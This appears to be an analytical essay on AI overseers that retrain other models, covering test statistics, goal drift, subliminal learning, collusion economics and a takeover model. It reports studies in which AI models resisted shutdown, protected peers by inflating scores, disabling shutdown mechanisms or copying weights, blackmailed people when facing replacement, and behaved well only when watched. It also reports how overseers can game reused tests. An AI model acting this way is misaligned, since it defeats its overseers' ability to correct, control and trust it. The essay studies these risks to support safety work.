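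*A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a framework that is closer to an AI overseer with write access. The framework changes a language model's safety controls while the model is in service. It is organized as a MAPE-K loop and includes an interface for people to manage the policies. Developers could give a model checker the rules of such a loop, but the checker would also need a description of how the language model responds to each change, and nobody has one as complete as PRISM's description of the grid.

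### The wrapper and the weights

Developers can prove a good deal about the ordinary software around the weights, although they can't prove what a correction will do to the weights themselves. This software controls what the overseer may change, the order of the steps, and how changes are undone. The table lists some properties that a model checker could prove.

| Property of the wrapper | What remains unproved |
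|---|---|
| The overseer can never write to the specification or the held-out tests | Whether the specification is right |
| A version goes live only if that exact version has passed its tests | Whether the tests would reveal the fault |
| A version can't go live if another overseer has changed the assistant since work on it began | Whether the two changes will work well together |
| The system can always restore the last approved version | Whether that version is safe against new tricks |

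The second property has the same form as Arcaini and colleagues' rule about the order of steps. The third guards against mistakes like the one behind Amazon's DNS failure. A model checker could have found that mistake if it allowed for a long pause between an Enactor's check and its next action.

The proofs should take little computing time. For the loop in Leuven, Weyns and Iftikhar's checker explored at most 3,158 states for any one property and needed a second or two on average. A wrapper that tracks which version is live, which tests it has passed and who is changing it shouldn't have many more states. A proof can't settle whether a company should always release changes in stages or who may order a return to an earlier version, because those are questions of policy.

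A proof also covers only the routes the engineers included in their model. If the overseer can edit the company's code, it might be able to change the wrapper. In the August 2026 study, the operating system blocked the agents' access to the test questions, which is a better safeguard than telling them not to look.

### How many tests a patch needs

The effect of a change to the weights has to be estimated from a sample of the model's answers. Suppose the company wants to show that a patched assistant gives harmful answers to fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful answer in n independent trials is

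(1 − p)^n

At p = 0.001, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in n requests falls to 5% when n = ln(0.05)/ln(0.999), or about 3,000. If the assistant gets through 3,000 requests without a harmful answer, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, because an assistant with a higher rate would pass the same test less than one time in 20.

The more patches an overseer releases, the more likely it is that a faulty one passes testing by luck. Suppose it makes 50 patches that each fail 1 request in 1,000, and each has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. To keep that chance to 5% across all 50, the company can allow each patch a 0.1% chance of a false pass. Each patch then needs ln(0.001)/ln(0.999), or about 6,900 clean trials.

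| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials for a single patch | Clean trials for each of 50 patches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 690 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 69,000 |

The number of trials needed per patch rises slowly as the allowance shrinks, because it depends on the logarithm of the allowance. Often nobody knows in advance how many patches there will be. In that case, the company could give patch number k an allowance of 5%/(k(k + 1)), and the total would never exceed 5%, however many patches there were. The first patch would need about 3,700 clean trials and the fiftieth about 10,800.

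These tests also reject many good patches. An assistant that fails only 1 request in 10,000 is ten times safer than the company requires, but it has just a 74% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, and a 50% chance of completing 6,900. For a single patch, the company could run about 4,700 trials and allow one failure. This gives the same confidence, and the good assistant would pass 92% of the time.

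If the grader misses a fifth of the harmful answers, the test needs a quarter more trials. If it wrongly marks 1 good answer in 1,000 as harmful, even a perfect assistant will fail the 3,000-trial test 95% of the time, unless people review the answers the grader flags.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble what users will send. A test with 3,000 requests may contain 30 basic tricks, each in 100 versions. If the assistant responds the same way to every version of a trick, the company has effectively run only 30 trials. The calculation also covers only one kind of failure at one rate. The tests of general ability in the August 2026 study were so short that even a perfect score would only have ruled out an error rate of about 1 in 100 or higher.

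Ruling out very rare failures takes an impractical number of trials. If one in a million decisions made by Anthropic's internal agents in August 2026 had been seriously harmful, there would have been more than a thousand such decisions that month. Ruling out that rate would take roughly three million trials without a failure. Developers can find rare failures to fix faster by testing with hostile requests, but this doesn't tell them how often users will encounter the failures they missed.

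### Reusing the same test

Testing fifty patches with 6,900 new requests each would take 345,000 requests, so a company would prefer to write 6,900 and reuse them for every patch. But the formula assumes that each patch is independent of the test, which stops being true once the overseer has seen a result.

Suppose the overseer learns which seven requests the assistant failed and trains it on them. The next version passes those seven, but its failure rate on other requests may be unchanged. This can happen even if the overseer isn't trying to cheat and is only repairing the faults it can see.

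If the overseer learns nothing except whether each patch passed, the damage is much smaller, and one can calculate a limit. Its second patch may depend on whether the first one passed, so there are two possible second patches, four possible third ones, and about 2^50 possible patches over 50 rounds. The test set has to be large enough that it probably wouldn't pass a bad patch anywhere among them:

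n = (50·ln 2 + ln 20)/0.001 ≈ 37,600

That is more than five times as many requests as one patch needs, but only about a ninth of what 50 new tests would need. The guarantee holds no matter how the overseer uses the results, even if it deliberately games the test, as long as it learns nothing else about the requests.

If the overseer also learns the exact number of failures, each round can end in thousands of ways instead of two. By the same reasoning, the test set then needs about 660,000 requests, so new tests would take less work. This is a worst case, and an overseer that just wants to improve the assistant would probably learn much less from the scores. If the overseer sees the requests themselves, the argument gives no guarantee, however large the test set is.

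A test that returns only "pass" or "fail" is the easiest to reuse, but it gives the overseer almost no help in finding the next correction. For that, the company needs a separate set of requests that the overseer can study freely. Results on this set don't count as evidence that a patch is safe.

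## Goal drift through repeated correction

Goal drift is the gradual movement of a model's objectives or values away from those its developers intended. It can happen even when a company tests every correction to its assistant, because each correction changes the objectives or values too little to fail a test. Together, the corrections can produce an assistant the company would never have approved in one step.

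In the earlier examples, the overseer measured the refusal setting x after every correction, so it could notice and undo its own random mistakes. It can't do this for a quality it doesn't measure or judges by a slightly wrong standard.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the company has 100 test dilemmas in which caution conflicts with what the user wants. Let D be the number of dilemmas in which the assistant overrides the user, minus the number in which the original version did. Nobody has asked the overseer to change D, but each correction shifts it by an average bias b plus a random error of typical size σ. After n corrections, the expected shift is nb, while the random errors partly cancel and have a spread of only σ√n.

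With b = 0.1 and σ = 1, 100 corrections shift D by 10, give or take 10. In any one correction, the bias is a tenth the size of the random error and nearly impossible to notice. It matters more over a long series because the accumulated bias, nb, grows faster than the accumulated random error, σ√n.

A fixed reference can limit the drift. Suppose the training also penalises the assistant for differing from a saved early version, and this removes a share λ of the shift in each round:

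D(t+1) = (1 − λ)·D(t) + b + random error

On average, D stops growing when the pull, λD, equals the bias, b. That happens at D = b/λ, which is 2 when λ = 0.05.

| Corrections | Shift without a reference | Shift with λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 ± 1 | 0.1 ± 1 |
| 10 | 1 ± 3.2 | 0.8 ± 2.6 |
| 100 | 10 ± 10 | 2 ± 3.2 |
| 400 | 40 ± 20 | 2 ± 3.2 |

The numbers are invented, and the model makes the strong assumptions that drift is a single quantity, the bias is constant and the errors are independent. If the same grader makes the same kind of mistake for many rounds, the errors are correlated and the spread grows faster than √n. The pull toward the reference resists good changes as well as bad ones, so the reference has to describe values the company still wants.

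A test that compares each version only with the one before it would miss this drift. If the company rejected any correction that moved D by more than three points, about 99.7% of these corrections would pass. A comparison with the original assistant would show a ten-point shift fairly clearly. For this reason, *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for monitoring self-improving models, measures drift from the initial model.

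### How an overseer reads a specification

An overseer that works from a written specification has to interpret it, and its interpretation can differ from what the writers intended. AI companies have relied on such interpretations since at least 2022, when Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, which describes how the company trained an assistant to be harmless using a short list of principles, without people labelling harmful answers.

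The method has two stages. In the first, a model answers harmful requests, a copy of it criticises each answer against a randomly chosen principle, and the model revises the answer. Developers then train a new model on the revisions. In the second stage, AI feedback based on the written principles provides the rewards.

People write the principles, but a model interprets them in each case. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that a judge told to minimise harm might count only physical injury, or might include hurt feelings and damaged reputations, and could switch between the two unpredictably. In one example, GPT-4 controls an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm. A couple wants to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 locks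 them in the lift to keep them safe, then later releases them because it decides that holding them longer might do more harm than good.

In the drift model, a judge that switches between readings of a principle adds random error, while one that always misreads it in the same way adds bias. Most remedies work better against random error. Luxi He and colleagues rewrote ambiguous rules and told a panel of AI judges which method of interpretation to use, and the panel then gave more consistent verdicts on 5,000 scenarios. But a panel can agree on a reading that the people who wrote the rules never meant.

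Looking for disagreement between models has the same limit. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compares how twelve leading models respond to more than 300,000 scenarios in which principles conflict. Violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common where the models disagreed strongly. Developers can use such disagreement to find vague passages, but not passages that every model misreads in the same way. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes adding a set of human decisions about particular cases, which would at least provide an external standard for an overseer's reading of the specification.

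*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) describes a descendant of constitutional AI that leaves even less to people. One model invents the training tasks, writes the marking criteria, grades its own answers and learns from the grades. People supply the specification, a list of subjects and possible dangers, and some general instructions. Using this method, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters produced 14,274 training prompts.

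The method cut the rate of misaligned behaviour from 79% to 4% in simulated scenarios where an AI agent faces replacement and can respond by blackmailing someone, leaking secrets or letting a person die. It also made the model less likely to carry out harmful tasks with software tools, lowering its harm score from 22.6 to 14.8 out of 100.

However, the improvement depended on how the model judged itself. When it graded answers only on whether they followed the specification in general, without criteria for each task, a version trained on those grades had a harm score of 26.7, worse than before training. In a pilot test of a simpler method, the model answered a sample of prompts with the specification in view, then graded its own answers and found nothing wrong with any of them, which left nothing for training to correct. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues acknowledge that SIGMA amplifies the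 model's own interpretation of the specification and could reinforce flawed or narrow values in it. They ran only one round, so the experiment doesn't show whether misreadings accumulate.

### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge may also favour answers that resemble its own. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer contains commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it wrongly if they had written it. On a coding test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own answers, though only 3% of its verdicts were wrong. On medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, the bias shifted scores by up to ten points. A majority vote among several judges reduced the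 bias but did not remove it.

Much of a judge's apparent preference for its own answers may be uncertainty rather than favouritism. A judge that got a question wrong often can't tell which of two answers to it is better, and may choose its own by chance. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's own bad answer with an equally bad one from another model and checked how often the judge still chose it. Uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured, and half of the experiments were no longer statistically significant.

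Some bias remained. On a test of helpfulness, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model favoured its own inferior answers by about 12 percentage points more than other models' equally inferior ones. Pombal and colleagues also report that the bias persists when they control for question difficulty and judge quality. The two studies used different kinds of grading and mostly different models, so the true size of the effect is unsettled. Drift depends on whether the bias is real, because an uncertain judge mainly adds random error, while a judge with a real preference pushes the same way in every round. Even a tenth of the original estimate could therefore add up over hundreds of corrections.

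An overseer with write access may also overrate an assistant it has helped train. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judges favour models whose training data came from the judge itself or a related model, and that this bias is harder to detect than previously known biases. An overseer is in this position when it writes training examples and then grades the retrained assistant. Its corrections make the assistant's answers more like its own, and it may then score the assistant higher for the resemblance.

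### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Inspecting the training data an overseer writes may not stop its values from spreading, because a model can pick up another model's traits from data that doesn't mention them. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025.

In their best-known experiment, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls continues sequences of numbers. A filter discards any output that isn't correctly formatted numbers (23% to 38% of it in their experiments). A "student" model then trains on 10,000 of the remaining sequences and becomes more likely to name the owl when asked for its favourite animal. The effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning. It was consistent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models but less consistent for open models.

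A preference normally passes from teacher to student only if the two models share a base model, meaning that both started from the same weights, or at least behave very similarly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love owls has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the teacher's activations. The vector makes the teacher talk about owls, but it also slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. A student with the same base model can imitate those choices by learning a similar vector, which also gives it the love of owls. In a different model, the same preference corresponds to a different vector and changes the choice of numbers in a different way. Removing the vector from the teacher's activations eliminated nearly all of the effect.

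Later work also shows that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In one case, a student's rate of naming the wolf rose from about 9% to 50%, but fell to 13% when they removed the standard system prompt that the student had seen in training. Additions that were too small or too large transmitted the preference weakly, and training all the weights did not transmit it at all. Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only in low-rank training.

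This is reassuring for companies that retrain all of a model's weights, but an overseer that makes many quick repairs might well use LoRA because it takes little compute. A company that uses a copy of its assistant as the overseer would also meet the condition that the two models share a base. The agents in the August 2026 study mostly didn't have this problem, because Claude was correcting unrelated models and the rules did not let it write their training answers.

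Testing the student for the overseer's known biases may not be enough. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which covers 30 traits each for animals, cities and colours, students also acquired preferences for things similar to the teacher's favourite. These preferences often grew more than the preference for the favourite itself.

Inspecting training data for a hidden bias works better if the developer knows which model wrote it. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) compared filtered text with clean text to identify the subject of a hidden bias. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, their method scored 0.83 when they knew which model wrote the text and 0.46 when they did not. A company normally knows which overseer wrote its training data, so it would have the easier task.

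### When the standard moves with the model

An overseer's bias can also grow when a company replaces the overseer, because the new one may learn from data that the old one wrote or filtered. The researcher Quintin Pope gives the example of a model with a slight bias against a demographic group that removes "factually implausible" texts from its successor's training data. It is a little too quick to remove favourable texts about the group and too slow to remove hostile ones, so the successor is more biased and filters more unfairly.

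In the drift model, the bias then grows with the shift, say to b + cD, where c is the strength of this feedback. If c is smaller than λ, the average shift still settles, but at b/(λ − c), which is 5 instead of 2 with the earlier values and c = 0.03. If c is larger than λ, the shift grows without limit. At c = 0.07 it reaches about 31 after 100 corrections, even though the reference still pulls the assistant back.

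Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and superstitious optimism. Each model then wrote training data for the next one, which started again from the original weights. Over many rounds, the traits usually persisted or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs. When they wrote chat answers, small changes could stop a trait from growing. In one set-up, superstitious optimism increased when the first model had learned from 24 examples, but died out when it had learned from 26.

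Traits grew reliably when each round instead continued from the previous model, often while the answers remained coherent. This version used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The favoured answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. When the researchers went back to starting each round from the original model, the growth almost always disappeared.

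This training method penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, but in the continuing version the reference was the model from the previous round, so the penalty limited the size of each step without limiting the total distance. The experiment is also a rather harsh test, because it rewarded the newest model's habits in every round, whereas a real overseer would favour some of those habits and penalise others.

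In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a subliminal trait through ten generations of models. They trained three copies of a small Qwen model to favour owls, and each copy wrote number sequences to train a fresh copy of the original. At first the models mentioned owls in every test answer. The share fell to 56% after one generation and 21% after ten, while the original model, without this training, never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The researchers had picked two of the three copies because their output contained unusually many usable sequences, so the trait might fade faster elsewhere.

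When Vo and colleagues removed the standard system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls. But their activations were still shifted in the owl direction, and adding a tenth-generation model's shift to the original model made it mention owls. A developer who tested only without that prompt would have wrongly concluded that the trait was gone.

The most worrying result comes from *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026). In self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a request with an extra cue, such as the word "Excellent", while the student receives only the request and learns to answer as the teacher would. The updated model becomes the teacher for the next round. The researchers trained the models on 20 harmful requests that the models initially refused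 or answered safely.

They then measured how often the models complied with 440 other unsafe requests. When the teacher wrote the training answers, compliance rose from 31% to 97% for a Qwen model and from 26% to 94% for Microsoft's Phi-4. The rise was smaller when the student wrote them. With a simulated user who praised refusals in place of the cue, the Qwen model's compliance still rose to as much as 64%. The models did as well as before at mathematics and following instructions, so a test of general ability would have missed the change.

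These figures measure each model at its most misaligned point in training, so they show how far the drift can go, not where it usually ends. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not cause the effect, but harmless prompts that the researchers selected to cause it did. Nobody in this loop wanted the models to become less safe, and the training started from answers that any reviewer would have approved.

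In all these experiments, the starting point of each round seems to matter more than the number of rounds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't test restarts, so this is an inference from experiments that used different methods. An overseer could start every correction from the original assistant, but it would have to keep the training examples from all its earlier corrections and train on them again each time. If those examples carry the overseer's bias, restarting will not remove it.

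### Why an overseer might correct its own drift

In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known argument that drift can correct itself. A corrigible AI helps people notice and fix its mistakes. Christiano accepts that an AI with slightly wrong values would normally pass them on to its successors, perhaps with new distortions. But he argues that a corrigible AI would try to build successors that share people's preferences, even where its own differ. If the first AI is corrigible enough, each generation should be more corrigible than the last.

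In the drift model, such an overseer provides its own pull, even without a fixed reference. If it finds and removes 20% of D in each round, a bias of 0.1 produces a shift of only 0.5. But it can only remove errors it recognises. If half of the bias affects values that the overseer mistakenly thinks are correct, the shift from that half reaches 5 after 100 corrections and keeps growing, while the shift from the other half settles at 0.25.

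The argument holds only if the overseer treats its idea of what people want as possibly wrong and people can show it where it is wrong. People who see only the overseer's reports may not know where it is wrong. The overseer also has to remove errors faster than its corrections and successors add them. Most importantly, the corrections must not weaken its willingness to accept correction. This is the hardest condition to guarantee, because training produces that willingness in the same way as any other trait and can presumably also erode it.

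SIGMA offers some support for Christiano's argument, since a model improved its own safety guided by little more than a specification. In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, models that began by refusing moved steadily away from refusal, which shows that a safe starting point isn't enough. But those models were only imitating themselves and had no instruction to find and correct errors, so the result doesn't test Christiano's argument directly. A better test would run a method like SIGMA for many rounds and measure drift using human judgements that the model never sees.

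Even if the process converges, it may settle on the wrong values. *The Alignment Game* (2025) analyses a theoretical case in which a model's owner and the public repeatedly select the outputs that train the next version. Depending on how their preferences differ, the process can collapse into a narrow consensus, settle on the lowest common denominator or mainly serve the owner. The model becomes stable in each case, which would look much like success from inside the loop.

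## Collusion between overseer and overseen model

An overseer that passes an answer it should have flagged may be colluding with the model it oversees, or it may have missed the fault because it has the same weaknesses as the model. Collusion means that the two act together against the interests of the people they serve. It can be an explicit agreement, in which the model offers the overseer something in return for a good verdict. It can also be tacit, with no messages exchanged. For example, the overseer might go easy on the model because it expects the same leniency when a copy of the model grades the overseer's work. A shared weakness can look exactly like collusion from outside, but measures against collusion won't remove it.

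An overseer might pass faulty work because it has an agreement with the model it oversees, because it is tacitly lenient, or because the two share a blind spot. An agreement needs some exchange, which may show up in the records. To help tell leniency from a blind spot, developers can hide from the overseer whose work it is grading and what a bad verdict leads to. Leniency should then shrink, but a blind spot should stay the same, because the overseer would miss that fault in anyone's work.

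### When a supervisor reports honestly

Economists have studied dishonest supervision since the 1980s. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes a production engineer who inspects a sample of a worker's pieces and tells the owner how many are faulty. An engineer on a fixed salary neither gains nor loses by lying, so a worker who would lose pay over a bad report can get a good one in return for a small favour. In the extreme case, the owner learns nothing from the engineer and would do better not to hire one.

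The favours are rarely money, because money leaves evidence. Tirole's examples include workers who refrain from strikes and complaints to help their foreman, and supervisors who reward loyalty with grades and promotions. These deals are easier to sustain when the same people work together for years, so some organisations rotate their supervisors. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes supervisors who misreport what they found from those who accept a favour to stop looking.

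*Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) explains Tirole's 1986 version of the theory. When conditions are good, the worker can produce a lot with little effort. The owner pays a bonus for high output so that the worker won't pretend conditions are bad. If the supervisor can prove that conditions are good, the owner doesn't need to pay this bonus, so the worker will offer the supervisor up to the full bonus to suppress the proof. The owner can prevent the deal by rewarding the supervisor for the proof and by cutting the bonus so that the worker has less to lose.

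In this version, a favour is worth as much to the supervisor as it costs the worker. Usually some of the value gets lost on the way. If k is the share that arrives, from 0 to 1, the supervisor reports honestly when

reward for reporting ≥ k × what the supervised party stands to lose

Suppose the worker would lose 100 if reported, and k = 0.4. The worker would pay up to 100 to avoid the report, but the supervisor would receive only 40 of it, so a reward of 40 from the owner is enough to get the supervisor to report. At k = 1, the owner would have to pay 100.

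Reducing what the overseen party stands to gain from collusion also works. Laffont and Tirole conclude in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* that when an interest group might capture its regulator, organisations respond by reducing the group's stake in regulation, for instance by giving regulated firms weaker financial incentives.

Rewards for reporting are riskier with an AI overseer than with the supervisor in Tirole's 1986 theory, who can hide proof but can't invent it. An overseer's verdict that an assistant wrongly refused a request is a judgement, so rewarding every reported fault would also reward false alarms. If the overseer has write access, each false alarm could lead to an unnecessary correction.

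### How write access could raise k

This argument is inferred from incentives, not from experiments. An overseer that only reports can give a model a good verdict, but the model has few ways to return the favour. An overseer with write access helps shape the next version of the model. It can spare the model a correction or give it favourable training, and it can train the model to behave in ways that suit the overseer. It delivers these favours through the normal correction process, so they lose little of their value.

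Collusion would also be hard to recognise. Tirole points out that a defence contractor who hires a helpful official can always say that the official is talented. Openness may even help the two sides collude. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) argue in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that when a firm publicly hires a friendly regulator, future regulators learn that being accommodating pays. Similarly, an overseer could defend a lenient correction as a cautious one, and past corrections could show later overseers what to expect.

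If write access raised k from 0.4 to 0.8, the reward needed for honest reporting would double from 40 to 80, and a developer who still offered 40 would no longer get honest reports. The stake could also rise, because the overseer's verdict would change the model without review by a person who might disagree.

However, write access creates records. A developer who keeps every version and training set can compare them later, whereas if an overseer never writes a report, there is nothing to inspect. The effect on k probably depends on the kind of access, since a favour is easier to spot in written instructions than in training data.

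### Whether AI systems have anything at stake

The supervision condition assumes that both parties care what happens to them, which is far from obvious for AI. Once a model is deployed with fixed weights, a verdict brings it no wage and usually no training reward. But the economic analysis still applies if the systems consistently act as though they prefer some outcomes to others, whether or not they have feelings.

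An overseer might also act as though the other model's survival mattered in itself. If that survival is worth v to the overseer, the reward must be at least v + k × the stake. With v = 30 in the earlier example, the minimum reward rises from 40 to 70. Some reward is necessary even when the other model can offer nothing.

Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found behaviour of this kind in 2026 and called it peer preservation. They asked seven leading models to evaluate another model or manage the files containing its weights, in scenarios where doing the job faithfully would get that model shut down. Without being told to, all seven sometimes prevented this, for instance by inflating the other model's scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying the weights elsewhere (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, *Fortune*).

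Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the records showed that it had worked well with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused the task openly and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. The models also protected peers with which they had a bad history, though less often.

A model can also become more likely to resist its own shutdown when another model is present. In a separate experiment, Yang found in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* that GPT-4o resisted its own shutdown in 1% of trials without a peer and 43% with one. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 2% to 83%. The four models Yang tested ranged from overriding the shutdown decision to complying fully, so a developer can't assume that every overseer has the problem.

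Critics mostly dispute what the behaviour means. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) quotes John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai, who thinks it unsurprising that models trained on human writing imitate human protectiveness. Others object that the study treats models too much like people, or that the models may have recognised a simulation. Yujin Potter, a co-author of the study, replied that "peer preservation" describes an outcome, not a motive. For an overseer, the outcome matters most, since an inflated score does the same damage whatever caused it. The cause, which the researchers don't know, still matters for choosing a remedy and for predicting whether the behaviour would appear outside the test. The researchers did see Gemini 3.1 Pro copy weights when they ran it in software that companies use for real agents, but the scenario was still invented.

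*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, narrows down the explanations. It repeated parts of the study with five models and found the same direction of effect in most scenarios, though not always the same size. Results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published figures by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team also got different results when it reran that model. The replication then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Across four models, the critics protected the human about as much as the AI.

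This suggests that the models are lenient toward anyone who would suffer from an honest verdict, and it is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems. If so, developers could reduce the problem by not telling a grader what its grades lead to, but they can hardly do this with an overseer that applies the correction itself. It is also uncertain whether models would protect one another from retraining, as they did from shutdown, because a retrained model stays in service.

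The replication also tracked one small model, OLMo-3-7B, through three training stages. The combined rate of the four kinds of misbehaviour changed little, from 16.3 to 15.1, but the rate of copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 while the rate of behaving well only when watched rose from 0.7 to 5.0. As with the side effects of consistency training, an overseer that measured only weight copying would have missed this rise.

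### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

Suppose the assistant checks each of its answers before sending it, the overseer checks it again, and each misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the misses have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is

m² + r·m·(1 − m)

where m is the share that each misses. With m = 0.1 and r = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. Out of 10,000 faults, 550 would get through instead of 100, although neither model is trying to protect the other.

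Adding more checkers similar to the assistant may not help much. Suppose the assistant and each checker miss 10% of faults, and they all succeed or fail together on half of the faults and independently on the other half, which gives a correlation of 0.5 between any two. The assistant and one checker together let 5.5% of faults through. Adding a second checker lowers that only to 5.05%, and no number of similar checkers can lower it below 5%. Replacing them with a single checker that misses 30% of faults, but independently of the assistant, would lower it to 3%.

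Training a model on its overseer's judgements may raise the correlation between their errors, because the training rewards agreement even where the overseer is wrong. Suppose the overseer and the assistant each miss ten of 100 faults, with one in common, so the correlation is 0. After retraining, the assistant might miss only six, all of them among the overseer's ten. The assistant has improved, but the number of faults missed by both models has risen from one to six, and the correlation has risen to about 0.76. Self-preference and subliminal learning could also raise the correlation.

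If an overseer removes every fault it can detect, the assistant's remaining faults are all ones the overseer can't detect. The overseer then reports that the assistant has no faults, much as a colluding overseer would.

These miss rates are invented, but a company could measure its own. With 1,000 known faults, it would expect about ten joint misses if the two models missed faults independently and about 55 if the correlation were 0.5. The test would still exclude undiscovered faults, where a shared blind spot would do the most harm.

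### When each agent leaves the problem to another

An overseer may also notice a fault and do nothing because dealing with it seems to be someone else's job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) reports this diffusion of responsibility in teams whose members all ran on the same model. In one task, a manager agent and eight coding agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

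Teams chose safety less often than a single agent did. The share of sepsis cases that teams caught was lower by about 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6, and only about one point with Sonnet 4.6.

Nothing in the task gave the agents a reason to protect one another. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, noticed fewer of its dangerous mistakes and were less likely to fix the ones they noticed. Across the five models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the gap to about four points, so they statistically accounted for 84% of it, though this doesn't prove they caused it. In a second task, building a news recommender, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model. All five models were versions of Claude.

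Of the remedies tried, the most reliable combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the safety of the whole program and had write access to every file. Reviews by other agents did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Neither did telling agents to report concerns to the manager, or making every agent responsible for safety and telling it to fix whatever it found.

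Srinivasan and colleagues' result is some of the best evidence for write access. An agent with a clear duty and the power to act on it did better than agents that could only review or report. But giving every agent that power without making one of them responsible did not work, so the result supports a single responsible overseer more than write access in general. Their safety lead was also editing ordinary code, where a bad edit is easier to undo than a bad change to a model's weights.

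A developer who sees an overseer ignore a fault should therefore check whether the overseer had been given responsibility for that fault before concluding that it colluded. Appointing a safety lead would probably help with diffusion of responsibility, but it would do little about a shared blind spot and could make collusion worse by concentrating power in one overseer.

### EleutherAI's model of governability

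The research group EleutherAI has built a mathematical model of whether AI that builds new AI will remain open to human oversight. It divides the AI's work into a cooperative part, which makes later systems easier for people to oversee and correct, and an uncooperative part, which makes this harder. The model shows how the effects of bargains between individual AI systems could build up, although it doesn't represent the bargains themselves.

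| Variable | What it measures | What increases it |
|---|---|---|
| u | Uncooperative share of AI labour | Accidents in cooperative work, and uncooperative AI reproducing its own traits |
| h | Human labour relative to AI labour | Nothing: it shrinks as AI labour grows |
| b | Known faults that nobody has fixed | Monitoring by people and cooperative AI |
| s | Faults that developers have fixed | Repairs to known faults |
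| e | Ways for faults to escape notice | More automation, and evasion by uncooperative AI |

The share of misbehaviour that developers have under control is f = s/(b + s + e). EleutherAI uses the word leakage for uncooperative behaviour that cooperative developers produce by accident. Call the leakage rate L, and let R be how well uncooperative AI reproduces its traits compared with cooperative AI. Once human labour is negligible, the new uncooperative labour is

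(1 − f) × [L·(1 − u) + R·u]

A simplified version shows why f matters so much. If f stays constant, R is 1, and developers turn all the labour they catch to cooperative use, the uncooperative share u settles at (1 − f)L/(f + L − fL). With L = 0.06, close to EleutherAI's central estimate, u settles at 8% if f is 0.4, 19% if f is 0.2, 35% if f is 0.1 and 100% if f is zero.

In the full model, f changes too. More uncooperative AI produces more evasion, which lowers f and lets the uncooperative share, u, grow further. This is a positive feedback loop like those in the adaptation graphs. Under the central estimates, u rises from 5% to about 25% and stays there. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it admits this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. In the model, u passes 10% when AI labour is about ten times human labour, roughly 1.4 years after the two are equal if growth continues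 at the assumed pace.

In the model, somewhat more leakage, slower repairs, or uncooperative AI that reproduces itself better can lead to a complete takeover. Any one of these changes would keep u below 10%: halving leakage, tripling monitoring, making repairs about six times as fast, or making uncooperative AI reproduce about 30% less well.

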